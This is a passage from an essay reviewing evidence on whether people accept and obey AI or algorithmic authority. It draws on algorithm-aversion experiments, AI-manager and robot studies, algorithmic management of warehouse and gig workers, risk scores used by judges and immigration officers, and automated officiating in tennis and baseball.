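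The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47 percent used a model they couldn't change, compared with 71 percent when they could move its predictions by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 percent when they could move them by only 2. Those in the 2-percentile group who used the model moved its predictions by 1.3 percentiles on average. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts than people who could only accept or reject it, because more of them used it.

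Suppose, for illustration, that staff in the earlier hypothetical company carried out directives at the same rates as these participants used the model. An AI whose decisions average 90 would be worth about 42 if staff could change nothing. If they could make tiny changes, it would be worth about 61, more than the human chief executive's 54. However, forecasts are easier to adjust than orders. A manager can lower a sales forecast slightly, but she can't make a slight change to an order to dismiss someone.

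In a third study, 818 people made one round of forecasts and then chose a method for the next. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of it and were more likely to choose it again, even after learning how well they had done. So giving people a little control over an algorithm seems to make them less likely to reject it after seeing it make mistakes.

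This desire for control extends to human advice. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among several causes of the aversion. Some of the resistance to an AI boss may therefore be resistance to having any boss. That part would not put the AI at a disadvantage, because a human boss would face it too.

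The first study also included a group who saw all the model's predictions and could use or ignore them. Their answers were about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with about 19 for people who answered without seeing the predictions. A person who fronts for an AI and reads its recommendation before thinking about a case may therefore end up close to that recommendation, even if she is free to decide otherwise.

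### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two findings can be reconciled. In the 2015 studies, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose it, so people may start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. The two sets of experiments also involved different levels of commitment, since moving your own estimate towards a piece of advice is a smaller commitment than letting a model determine your pay for ten rounds.

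Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. If this holds for AI managers, a company's finance staff would resist an AI finance chief more than its warehouse staff would. This would be a problem for the company, which needs its finance staff to spot the AI's mistakes without overruling it when it is right.

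Research summarised in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people like algorithms for objective tasks but are warier of them for tasks that call for subjective or moral judgement. A chief executive's work includes both, so staff might accept an AI's sales forecast but reject its view on which of two colleagues deserves promotion.

An employer should want people to know when to trust an AI, not just to trust it as much as possible. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to guess whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its predictions, while others also learned its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction or how often it was right about similar people. Information about the AI's performance improved people's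 decisions. Knowing its confidence, or its record on similar cases, also made them better at telling when to trust it.

This fits Raz's requirement that people be able to form a reliable belief about an authority. It also suggests that how an employer presents an AI's record matters. A record showing where the system tends to fail gives staff a reason to reject particular decisions, whereas a few memorable failures may turn staff against all its decisions. But the participants learned after each guess whether they were right, and an AI chief executive's staff would seldom get that feedback.

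### Instructions from robots

Some robot experiments come closer to testing directives, because the robot asks people to do something they would rather not do. Cormier and colleagues had either a human or a robot run a session of tedious computer work. Participants protested significantly more to the robot, according to McClurg's (2025) short review of this research in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*.

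Acceptance depends on whether people do the work, so protest is weak evidence that they reject an order. The bus driver who complained about her diversion still drove the route. More arguments with a robot supervisor may take up working time without reducing its authority. People may also argue more with a robot because they don't expect it to take offence.

Punishment may be harder to delegate to a machine. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and might not accept that it had the authority to punish. If so, an AI manager could lose authority when it disciplines someone, even if staff had followed its schedules for months. This would be less of a problem for an AI judge. It would need the cooperation of the guards, not the prisoner, and the guards have less reason to resent the sentence.

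Giving a robot an official position has had mixed effects. Saunderson and Nejat found that people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority figure. This suggests that a title can make a machine less persuasive, perhaps because people resent taking orders from something they think of as a tool. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, participants worked with both a human and a robot, and were more influenced by whichever had authority. That result fits Weber's account of rule-bound office, since people responded to the position rather than to whether a human or a robot held it. Researchers would need to test both arrangements with the same task before generalising from either result.

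### An AI that hands out the bonus

Managers also reward people. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 556 US adults played an online puzzle game in teams of three. Each team looked at a cartoon and had four minutes to agree which of five suspects was a robber. A manager, introduced as either a human or an AI, then gave one member a £0.50 bonus for being the best player, although the choice was actually random.

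Participants showed no strong preference for either kind of manager at the start. Afterwards, those who had won the bonus rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair, and were more willing to work with a similar one again. The losers rated their manager lower and were less willing to do so. Female managers, especially female AI managers, got particularly harsh judgements from people they had passed over.

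So people judged the manager largely by what it had done for them. Since only one of the three could win, either kind of manager would disappoint most of the team. Real managers have the same problem when five people want one promotion, and making the better choice doesn't help much if the other four can't recognize it.

A reputation for competence may help a little. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) ran two experiments using a similar game, in which all 2,505 participants had AI managers. In the first, some participants read that their manager solved problems well and tackled challenges confidently, while others read that it sometimes had difficulty with complex problems and tended to give in when others objected.

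By a standard measure of effect size, winning or losing explained about 7.5 percent of the variation in people's willingness to work with the AI. The AI's description explained less than 1 percent. It mattered mainly to the losers, who rated the competent-sounding AI higher on all six questions, including fairness and trust. People may take bad news better from a manager they think is good at its job, which is one way capability could lead to acceptance. But participants judged the AI's competence only from a description, so a company could get the same benefit by exaggerating how capable its AI is.

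The second experiment used pictures of faces instead of descriptions. Participants rated feminine-looking AI managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly when they had won. This is hard to reconcile with the harsh treatment of female AI managers in the earlier study, so a company would be unwise to choose its AI's gender based on this evidence.

Neither bonus study measured obedience, because the manager never told anyone to do anything. The field experiment on Mechanical Turk, in which people worked about equally well for AI and human managers, is better evidence on obedience. The bonus studies are more useful as a warning about surveys, because people's opinions of AI managers may change considerably once one has made a decision about their pay.

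### Moral pressure from an AI

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room has given it. Venerina and colleagues adapted his method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They divided 165 people into four groups. One group answered alone, and another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. A third group heard a synthetic voice they believed was an AI system's, and a fourth heard the voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer that went against the usual view.

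The AI that gave reasons influenced people 0.8 standard deviations more than the AI that gave only answers, a difference psychologists usually consider large. The human group influenced people 0.22 standard deviations more than the AI with reasons did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

With about 40 participants in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the six actors and the machine were equally influential. It also compared actors who gave no reasons with a machine that did. A group of people who explained themselves might have been more persuasive than either.

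The scoring, as the paper describes it, is also puzzling. Venerina and colleagues measured how far each person's answers were from the typical answers of people who had answered alone, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. But the actors and the AI argued against those typical answers, so conforming to them should increase the distance. Unless the description is wrong, the main result is hard to interpret.

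Another finding, which doesn't depend on this scoring, comes from comparing participants' spoken answers with the ones they wrote on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent in the group that heard an AI give reasons and 0.8 percent in the group whose AI gave none. People apparently went along with the human group in public while keeping their own opinions, but saw no need to pretend in front of a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

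If this carries over to work, an AI manager could not count on people's embarrassment about defying somebody to their face, which is one reason they obey a human. It would have to rely more on pay, rules and good arguments. But any agreement it did win might last longer when nobody was watching, which would matter to the supermarket whose night shift has no human supervisor.

The voice in this experiment was a recording that a researcher triggered, so unlike a real language model, it couldn't respond to objections. Venerina and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had affected them. A minister who consults such a system could sincerely believe that she had made up her own mind, so asking her wouldn't reveal who had real authority over the decision.

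### Enforcing rules and making them

People may accept an AI more readily when somebody else has written the rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that used short stories about invented companies. In the first four, a company put either an AI or a human executive in charge of checking that it met ethical standards, such as decent working conditions in its factories. Participants then said how willing they would be to buy from the company.

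Participants preferred the company with the AI. On a seven-point scale, the AI's advantage was small for an athletic shoe company (4.88 against 4.53, 259 people) and larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21, 299 people), where the score also covered how appropriate people found the checker's actions. Participants thought the AI was less likely to have hidden motives.

The stories encouraged this suspicion by mentioning the financial incentive to ignore the standards. The comparison was therefore between the AI and a human who had a conflict of interest. The AI might have no advantage over an independent inspector or a judge on a fixed salary.

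A direct test also did not support the explanation about motives. In the fourth study, with 601 people, the researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear, but both scores fell by more than a point and the advantage stayed about the same. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people's suspicion of other humans is too deep for one piece of information to remove. Alternatively, people may like the AI for an additional reason, such as its consistency.

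In the fifth study, 302 people rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average answer was 46.9 for enforcing existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. On average, then, people favoured the human for both jobs, though only slightly for enforcing rules. When asked why, 52 percent of those who considered rule-making said that moral decisions need a human, compared with 33 percent of those who considered enforcement.

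Judges apply existing rules, as when they fine a driver for speeding, but they also help make rules, as when they decide what counts as cruel treatment. If attitudes to companies carry over to courts, people would find an AI judge fairer when it applies a rule than when it helps make one. Cui and Yasseri mention research in which people considered algorithms unfair because they left out context and information that is hard to quantify. People could make the same complaint about GPT-4o's rulings in the simulated war crimes appeal, which took no account of whether the defendant was sympathetic.

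People who read a story about a court also have no stake in the outcome. In the bonus experiments, people's opinions of a manager's fairness depended heavily on whether they had won, and most trials have a loser. To find out whether citizens would accept an AI judge, a government should therefore compare the views of people who lost a case before one with those of people who lost before a human judge.

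### Obeying the machine or the experimenter

Participants in all these experiments knew that human researchers had set the task and would pay them for it. Someone who does what a robot asks in a university laboratory may therefore be obeying the university rather than the robot.

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, partly avoided this problem by sending the researcher out of the room. The researcher gave 44 students a short computer task, told them the experiment was over and left to fetch the paperwork for their course credits. A robot shaped like a small service table then rolled in with a tablet inviting the students to fill in a 300-question survey. Thirty-two picked up the tablet. They could stop after every 25 questions. They answered more questions for a robot 95 centimetres high than for one 132 centimetres high, whereas among humans, taller people tend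 to get more compliance.

But the students were still in a robotics laboratory and waiting for credits that the researcher controlled. They may have suspected, correctly, that the survey was part of the experiment. The researcher was steering the robot with a games controller. The study had no comparison group that received the same request from a person or found the tablet on a table, so it can't show how much the robot itself contributed.

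A similar ambiguity would exist in a company, where staff who follow an AI manager may be obeying the owner who installed it. This doesn't matter much to the owner, who only needs them to follow it. The laboratory results are relevant to an AI with this kind of borrowed authority, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would follow an AI that held an office in its own right, especially if it disagreed with the people who had appointed it. On this question, McClurg reports that Sembroski and colleagues found people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter.

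The stakes were also tiny. In the first admissions study, participants who chose their own predictions over the model's gave up about 40 cents on average, which may be a fair price for the pleasure of deciding. In the bonus game, the most anyone could lose was 50 pence. The experiments could underestimate how often people would obey an AI at work, because participants could walk out, whereas an employee who refuses an order may lose her job. They could also overestimate it, because filling in a survey hurts nobody, but a real manager sometimes has to give orders that hurt people.

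Finally, most participants made their decisions without seeing what anyone else did. In the example of the ten employees, a single refusal left the AI manager with one follower, but only because the others saw it. An experimenter who tested the employees one at a time would find that nine of the ten were willing to follow the manager under the right conditions, but could not tell that most of them were about to stop. To find that out, researchers would have to put whole teams under the same AI manager for several months and record the order in which people stopped following it.

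## Algorithms that already direct workers and officials

Some companies have used software to direct large workforces for years. Ride-hailing drivers, couriers and warehouse staff get their next task from a phone or handheld scanner, and mostly do it. Researchers use the term *algorithmic management* for software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers. *Algorithmic management in a work context*, by Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, describes the practice as spreading from gig work, in which people take short jobs through an app, to more standard employment.

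Much of this software is far less capable than the models that ran simulated companies, so people evidently don't need to think a machine is brilliant to follow its directives. They may instead comply because they are paid, because each order takes little effort, or because a company backs the software.

### How an app supervises a driver

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research from several fields and found that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, which is most of what a human supervisor does. A ride-hailing app, for example, does all three during one trip.

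Kellogg and colleagues describe research on how ride-hailing apps assign rides to drivers. Uber did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they had accepted the ride, so drivers found it hard to judge whether the trip would pay. Uber and Lyft also sent drivers their next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers could pause this queue, but it started again once they logged back in and accepted another ride.

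During the trip, Uber's app recorded how the driver braked and accelerated, and recommended a rest if the driving looked erratic. When three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe, Uber prompted the driver to go home. Where the law allows it, platforms can also automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level, and they don't always explain why.

Food-delivery apps are similar. They show couriers only some of the available shifts and orders. In the Amazon warehouse that Danaher discusses, a worker who ignored the software couldn't do the job.

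Many of these messages are formally offers, not directives, because the platforms treat drivers and couriers as independent contractors who can decline. But workers who decline can lose future work, which makes such an offer close to a directive. The freelance site Upwork, for example, hid the profiles of people who had not worked for 30 days, so clients could no longer find them.

Kellogg and colleagues point out that fully automated decisions also give workers fewer chances to appeal, and often allow fewer exceptions to the rules. A driver with a sick child, for example, can ask a human dispatcher for an easier shift, but may have nobody to ask when software assigns the shifts.

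### Working around the software

People who take orders from software learn to get around it. Some Uber drivers stayed in residential areas to avoid passengers coming out of bars, or logged off to avoid long trips. Some Airbnb hosts who wanted only long stays found that they could lose out by declining short ones directly, so they set filters that screened out those guests without a penalty. Freelancers offered to work for free in return for a good rating. Kellogg and colleagues call such tactics "algoactivism".

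These people followed the system where it could measure what they did, and did as they liked elsewhere. A company that looked only at those measurements would think they were complying very well.

Software at a telecommunications company recommended which customers sales staff should approach, but did not explain why, and the staff often disagreed with its choices. Because they earned commission, following a recommendation they thought was wrong could cost them money. They only pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them. Ride-hailing drivers have a better reason to cooperate, because they earn their money from the trips the app assigns.

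In one police force, managers created the post of intelligence officer to get other officers to act on a system that predicted crime. The intelligence officers instead began directing the police by their own, largely subjective, interpretations, so decisions that seemed to come from a machine were coming from people.

Workers have also resisted together. Drivers for the parcel company UPS won a union agreement that it would not discipline them on tracking data alone. App workers find it harder to organise because they seldom meet. One worker's refusal is also less likely to set off a collapse like the one in the example of the ten employees if the others can't see it. Online forums partly make up for this. App drivers use them to share advice on maximising their income or getting back into a locked account, and food couriers in Europe have used them to campaign against the delivery companies.

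### Pickers and packers

A driver who obeys an app might obey a human dispatcher just as readily, or more so. To compare the two, researchers have to keep the orders the same and change only who seems to give them. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) did this at an Alibaba warehouse for *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*.

The 50 workers in the experiment were pickers, who collect goods from shelves for customers' orders, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. Half scanned a barcode to get each list of about 20 items. The others got their lists from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm, according to Washington University's Olin Blog. Both groups then worked from the same kind of device, with lists of equal difficulty.

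Over two weeks and nearly 4,500 lists, pickers who thought an algorithm had assigned their work were 17.9 percent more productive than those who thought a person had. The gap was 15.6 percent after the researchers allowed for differences in workload, time of day and the workers themselves. Those pickers also considered the process fairer, although their lists were no fairer, and the ones who cared most about fairness sped up the most. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai attributes the gain to their belief in the procedure. Presumably a scanner, unlike a person, couldn't save the easy lists for friends.

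The pickers earned an hourly wage and gained nothing directly by working faster, so pay alone doesn't explain the difference. In the earlier arithmetic, a company gained by having a person announce an AI's decisions, but Alibaba's pickers worked more slowly when a human assigner did this.

Fifty people is a small sample, though a second field experiment gave similar results. Before the study, pickers had taken printed lists from a pile on a table, and some may have disliked having a person hand them the lists. Bai and colleagues also measured how hard people worked, not whether they would refuse an order. Pickers had little reason to refuse, because fetching 20 items from the shelves is well inside any picker's zone of indifference, the range of orders a person accepts without question.

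People seem less relaxed about software that judges them. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment on AI that tracks employees, evaluates their performance and recommends improvements. The better feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that the feedback came from an AI lowered productivity. This is the opposite of what happened with the pick lists. One explanation is that an evaluation might hurt employees' pride or prospects, whereas a list of goods implies nothing about the person collecting them.

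Packers, who put the collected goods into boxes, have more room to disobey. At Alibaba's warehouses an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022) that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution. Other times they couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions precisely, for example because fitting everything into the prescribed box was too fiddly.

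Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand. In a large randomised trial, packers switched boxes for 23.8 percent of the targeted packages under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5 percent under the old one. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5 percent.

Packers disobeyed 5.8 percent of instructions overall, but they disobeyed nearly a third of the instructions in one group. Overall compliance looks excellent partly because most packages are easy to pack. The new algorithm gave packers instructions that they were more willing to follow, rather than making the packers themselves more obedient. This approach follows from the models of authority by Mailath, Postlewaite and Morris. In theory, the new instructions used box space less efficiently, but they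 saved time in practice.

### Merchants who overrule the software

Companies explicitly allow some employees to override algorithms. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average.

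The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing. A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool probably had less data to learn from, while a merchant might have known that a new car model would soon need the part. The retailer could have kept most of the benefit of human judgement by allowing overrides only for growing products.

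Other shop staff override software in ways that are harder to defend. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it hadn't recommended. The researchers suspected behavioural biases.

An employer can also use one algorithm to decide when people may overrule another. In an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked the staff's proposed price changes that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly. This improved results on average, though the staff's other changes may still have added value. In the human front calculation, overrides became worthwhile once the chief executive could tell which decisions were bad. Here, software provided some of that judgment, but it left staff with even less say.

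### Judges and immigration officers

Judges have much more freedom to ignore software than packers do. From July 2002, courts across the US state of Virginia used a points score to find the quarter of eligible drug, theft and fraud offenders who were least likely to commit another serious crime. A ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended these offenders for diversion, meaning probation or, in more serious cases, a shorter stay in jail.

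Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges gave alternatives to incarceration to fewer than half of the offenders recommended for them on the basis of a risk score. Still, offenders who only just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The overall share of offenders behind bars didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that fewer reoffended. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

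Virginia's judges had to give written reasons for departing from the ordinary sentencing guidelines, and they followed them about 80 percent of the time. They could ignore a recommendation for diversion without writing anything, because the score only added diversion to the sentences that counted as compliant. The requirement to give reasons may explain part of the difference in compliance, although guidelines that allow a range of sentences are also easier to follow. Prosecutors also shaped many sentences through plea bargains, so judges weren't solely responsible for the overrides.

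The judges were especially lenient with young offenders, even though youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, while the actual rise was 4 points. In the version they published in 2024, they add that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young offenders' sentences.

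A more accurate score might not have changed these judges' minds, because their disagreement seems to have been about what sentencing is for. Anyone who thought a 19-year-old deserved another chance would object to an AI judge for the same reason, even if its forecasts were excellent.

Good overrides are easier to tell from bad ones in bail decisions, because a judge deciding on pretrial release is mainly supposed to consider whether the defendant will offend or fail to appear. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail in one US city and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* notes that a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm. Banning overrides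 would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also decide whether to detain people, but unlike judges they answer to supervisors. Until June 2017, their software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that these changes cut releases from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent.

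Before the change, officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, but they overrode recommendations to release well over half the time. After it, they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often. According to Hausman, Virginia's judges, by comparison, overrode 57 percent of recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of recommendations against it.

### Trust and fear look alike

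An override rate near zero could mean that people trust the software, already agree with it, or fear the consequences of overriding it. Trust does not easily explain ICE's figures. Officers who trusted the tool should have followed it when it recommended release, and should have overridden it more once it stopped recommending release for anyone. They may have preferred detention all along, but they also had little reason to order a release against the tool's advice, because supervisors became more likely to overrule such orders after the change.

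Elected judges offer another way to separate the explanations, because their fear of criticism rises before an election and falls afterwards. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. The algorithm was no more accurate in those weeks, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so for that period, at least, the judges complied mostly because of how they would look to voters.

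Fear of blame can also make people more lenient. Kentucky gave its bail judges recommendations in some cases but not others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Stevenson and Doleac likewise thought that Virginia's scores for sex offenders might work as a "political shield".

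The supermarket shelf-stacker with the yoghurt would want the same protection. An AI office-holder could get a great deal of obedience this way even if nobody thought well of its decisions. But people who obey for protection have little reason to speak up when an order is bad.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because overrides include both a packer choosing a better box and a store manager ordering too early. To learn why workers comply, an employer would have to look at what happens when the software gets worse or when nobody is checking. People who trust the software for good reasons should follow it less when it gets worse, but just as much when nobody is checking.

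### Borrowed authority

These studies suggest that a company can easily get people to follow software when their income depends on it and each order requires little of them. Pickers and packers work under these conditions and nearly always comply. Virginia's judges had secure posts and made decisions that could put someone in prison for years, and they overrode more than half of the recommendations for diversion. But ICE officers also made serious decisions, and they almost never overrode the software when it recommended detention. So whether people have a boss may affect their compliance more than how serious their decisions are.

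One could also read the evidence as showing no machine authority. The telecommunications company, not its software, fired the sales staff. ICE's managers chose to detain more people and put that policy into a program. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they kept both formal and real authority and used the software to pass on their orders. Similarly, a driver who follows the Uber app's instructions may be obeying the company.

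Both software and human managers get their authority over workers from the company. A warehouse supervisor can tell people what to do because the company pays them and will back her up, and her authority ends on the day she leaves. The officials Weber described got their authority from rules in much the same way. If this borrowed authority counts for a supervisor, it should also count for a scanner that gives workers instructions. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the company backed both the person and the software, and workers did more when the software directed them.

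The objection is stronger for senior posts. Uber's app applies targets and penalties that its managers chose, whereas a chief executive or a minister is supposed to choose them. Warehouse staff who let a scanner pick their next shelf might not accept its decision to close the warehouse. A company could test this further by letting an AI manager set some policies itself and then having a human supervisor openly disagree with it. If the staff followed the supervisor every time, the AI's authority would have depended entirely on human backing.

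## Sports officials replaced by machines

Tennis and baseball have both handed rulings by specific officials over to machines, and the dates and error rates are public. In tennis, line judges call a ball "out" when it lands outside the court. In baseball, the plate umpire decides whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate whose height depends on the batter's. The pitch counts as a strike if it did and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

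### Line judges leave the court

Wimbledon first used ball-tracking technology as a check on line judges. Officials still made every call, but from 2007 to 2024 players could challenge one and have a video review settle it, as Dayton Daily News' *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed* explains.

With live electronic calling, cameras track every ball and an automated voice makes the call at once. The ATP, which runs the men's tour, first tried this at a tournament in Milan in 2017 (ATP Tour, 2023). Use spread after the Covid-19 pandemic began, and the US and Australian Opens became fully electronic in 2021 (TheStadiumBusiness, 2023). The pandemic probably gave tournaments a reason to want fewer people on court, though it didn't improve the cameras.

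In April 2023 the ATP announced that all its events would use live electronic line calling from 2025. Its chairman, Andrea Gaudenzi, said that "tradition is core to tennis" but that the sport deserved the most accurate officiating (SABC News). A chair umpire still oversees each match (TSN, *Electronic line calls at all ATP men's tennis events by 2025*, 2023).

Wimbledon also switched in 2025, after successful tests on its courts, according to ATP Tour's *Wimbledon embraces live electronic line calling* (2024). The French Open, which is played on clay, kept its line judges. AFP's *ATP to replace line judges with automatic technology* (2023) reports that clay was the hardest surface for the technology to judge accurately. Human calls are also easier to check on clay because the ball leaves a mark that an umpire can inspect. But eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025) reports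 that by July 2025 every event on the men's tour used automated calling, including those on clay. Accuracy alone therefore can't easily explain the French Open's decision.

### A failure on Centre Court

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was a point away from winning a game at Wimbledon when her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a backhand that was clearly long. The electronic line-calling system did not call it out. Its operators had mistakenly switched it off on part of one side of the court, and it missed three calls in that game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*.

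GB News' *Wimbledon issue apology after astonishing electronic fault* reports that nobody had told the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, about the fault, though he had called two of the balls out himself. This time he stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the players to replay the point. He had no video review to consult because Wimbledon had scrapped it along with the line judges, according to Associated Press (2025). Pavlyuchenkova lost the game and told him, "You took the game away from me," but she went on to win the match.

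Two days later the automated voice called "fault" after a player's shot had landed in, and the players had to replay that point too. Karen Khachanov, who lost the match, said he preferred line umpires and felt too alone on such a big court, according to RNZ (2025).

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it. Wimbledon's organisers apologised, blamed the operators and said they still had full confidence in the tracking. Sky Sports reports that they changed the system, but they did not bring back the line judges. Players who disliked this could only complain or withdraw.

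The tournament had also removed its line judges, who could have served as a backup. They would have noticed Kartal's shot, but a chair umpire has to watch the whole court. A company that replaced its middle managers with an AI system could have the same problem if the system failed.

### South Korea's automated strike zone

The Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), which runs South Korea's professional league, began testing an automated strike zone in its second-tier league in 2020. In October 2023, its board voted to adopt the system for the following season at a meeting attended by the presidents of the ten clubs, according to The Korea Times' *KBO to adopt robot umpire, pitch clock in 2024* (2023). The system judges every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The plate umpire hears the call through an earpiece and signals it, and everybody knows that the system made the decision.

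In April 2024 an umpire signalled a ball when the automated system had ruled the pitch a strike. The NC Dinos objected, and a live microphone picked up the umpires' discussion. Daum News' *KBO umps caught on mic conspiring to cover up missed call* (2024) reports that one umpire told a colleague to say he had heard "ball", adding, "This is the only way out for us." The crew then admitted to the crowd that the pitch had been a strike but let the wrong call stand, according to Daum News' *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*.

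The system's ruling was correct but had no effect because the umpire announced a different one. The KBO responded by giving every club a device that relays the system's calls in real time (*KBO gives clubs in-ear devices to track automated calls in real time*, The Korea Times, 2024). An umpire can still signal the wrong call, but both teams will know immediately.

Players distrusted the system too. After the star pitcher Ryu Hyun-jin complained about its calls that month, the KBO took the unusual step of publishing the tracking data for the disputed pitches, according to Star News Korea (2024). Officials also tested the system at all nine ballparks by firing balls from a pitching machine into a memory foam board marked with the strike zone. According to *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests* (Yoo, 2024), they concluded that stadiums differed less than some teams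 claimed.

Players also disputed where the strike zone should be, which more precise measurement could not have settled. *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball* (2024), a study of 2,515 KBO games, found the system's zone more consistent than the umpires' but narrower and higher. After surveying players, the KBO lowered the zone for 2025 by about a centimetre for a batter 180 centimetres tall, according to Kim (2024).

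Players were still complaining about the automated strike zone in its third season. In May 2026 the Dinos' captain, Park Min-woo, said that the zone was different at every stadium, according to Star News Korea (2026). A club official told the same outlet that some foreign pitchers had lost their jobs because they couldn't adapt. But the players kept playing under the system's calls. Fans were happier with it, and in the league's 2024 survey of 8,000 people, the automated zone scored highest of the new rules for its effect on the league, at 88.7 percent, according to Park, a reporter for the news site My Daily.

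Some players had more to lose from the system than others. Popular Science reports that University of Michigan researchers found that top-ranked hitters walked less and struck out more in 2024 than the year before, while their overall hitting changed less. The researchers infer that umpires had been giving famous batters the benefit of the doubt, although they found no similar pattern for famous pitchers. If they are right, the system's fairness gave these hitters a reason to dislike it.

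### Major League Baseball keeps the umpire

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top league in North America, introduced a weaker version in 2026. The human umpire still calls every pitch, but a pitcher, catcher or batter who disagrees can immediately challenge the call and have it checked by cameras. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins, according to MLB (2025). A challenge takes about 15 seconds. Wimbledon had just abandoned a similar arrangement.

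KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54 percent. Catchers won 59 percent of their challenges, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent. The success rate fell from 61 percent in the first three innings to 40 percent in the ninth, when players have little reason to save a challenge. In the playoffs, teams challenged more often and batters won more of their challenges, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

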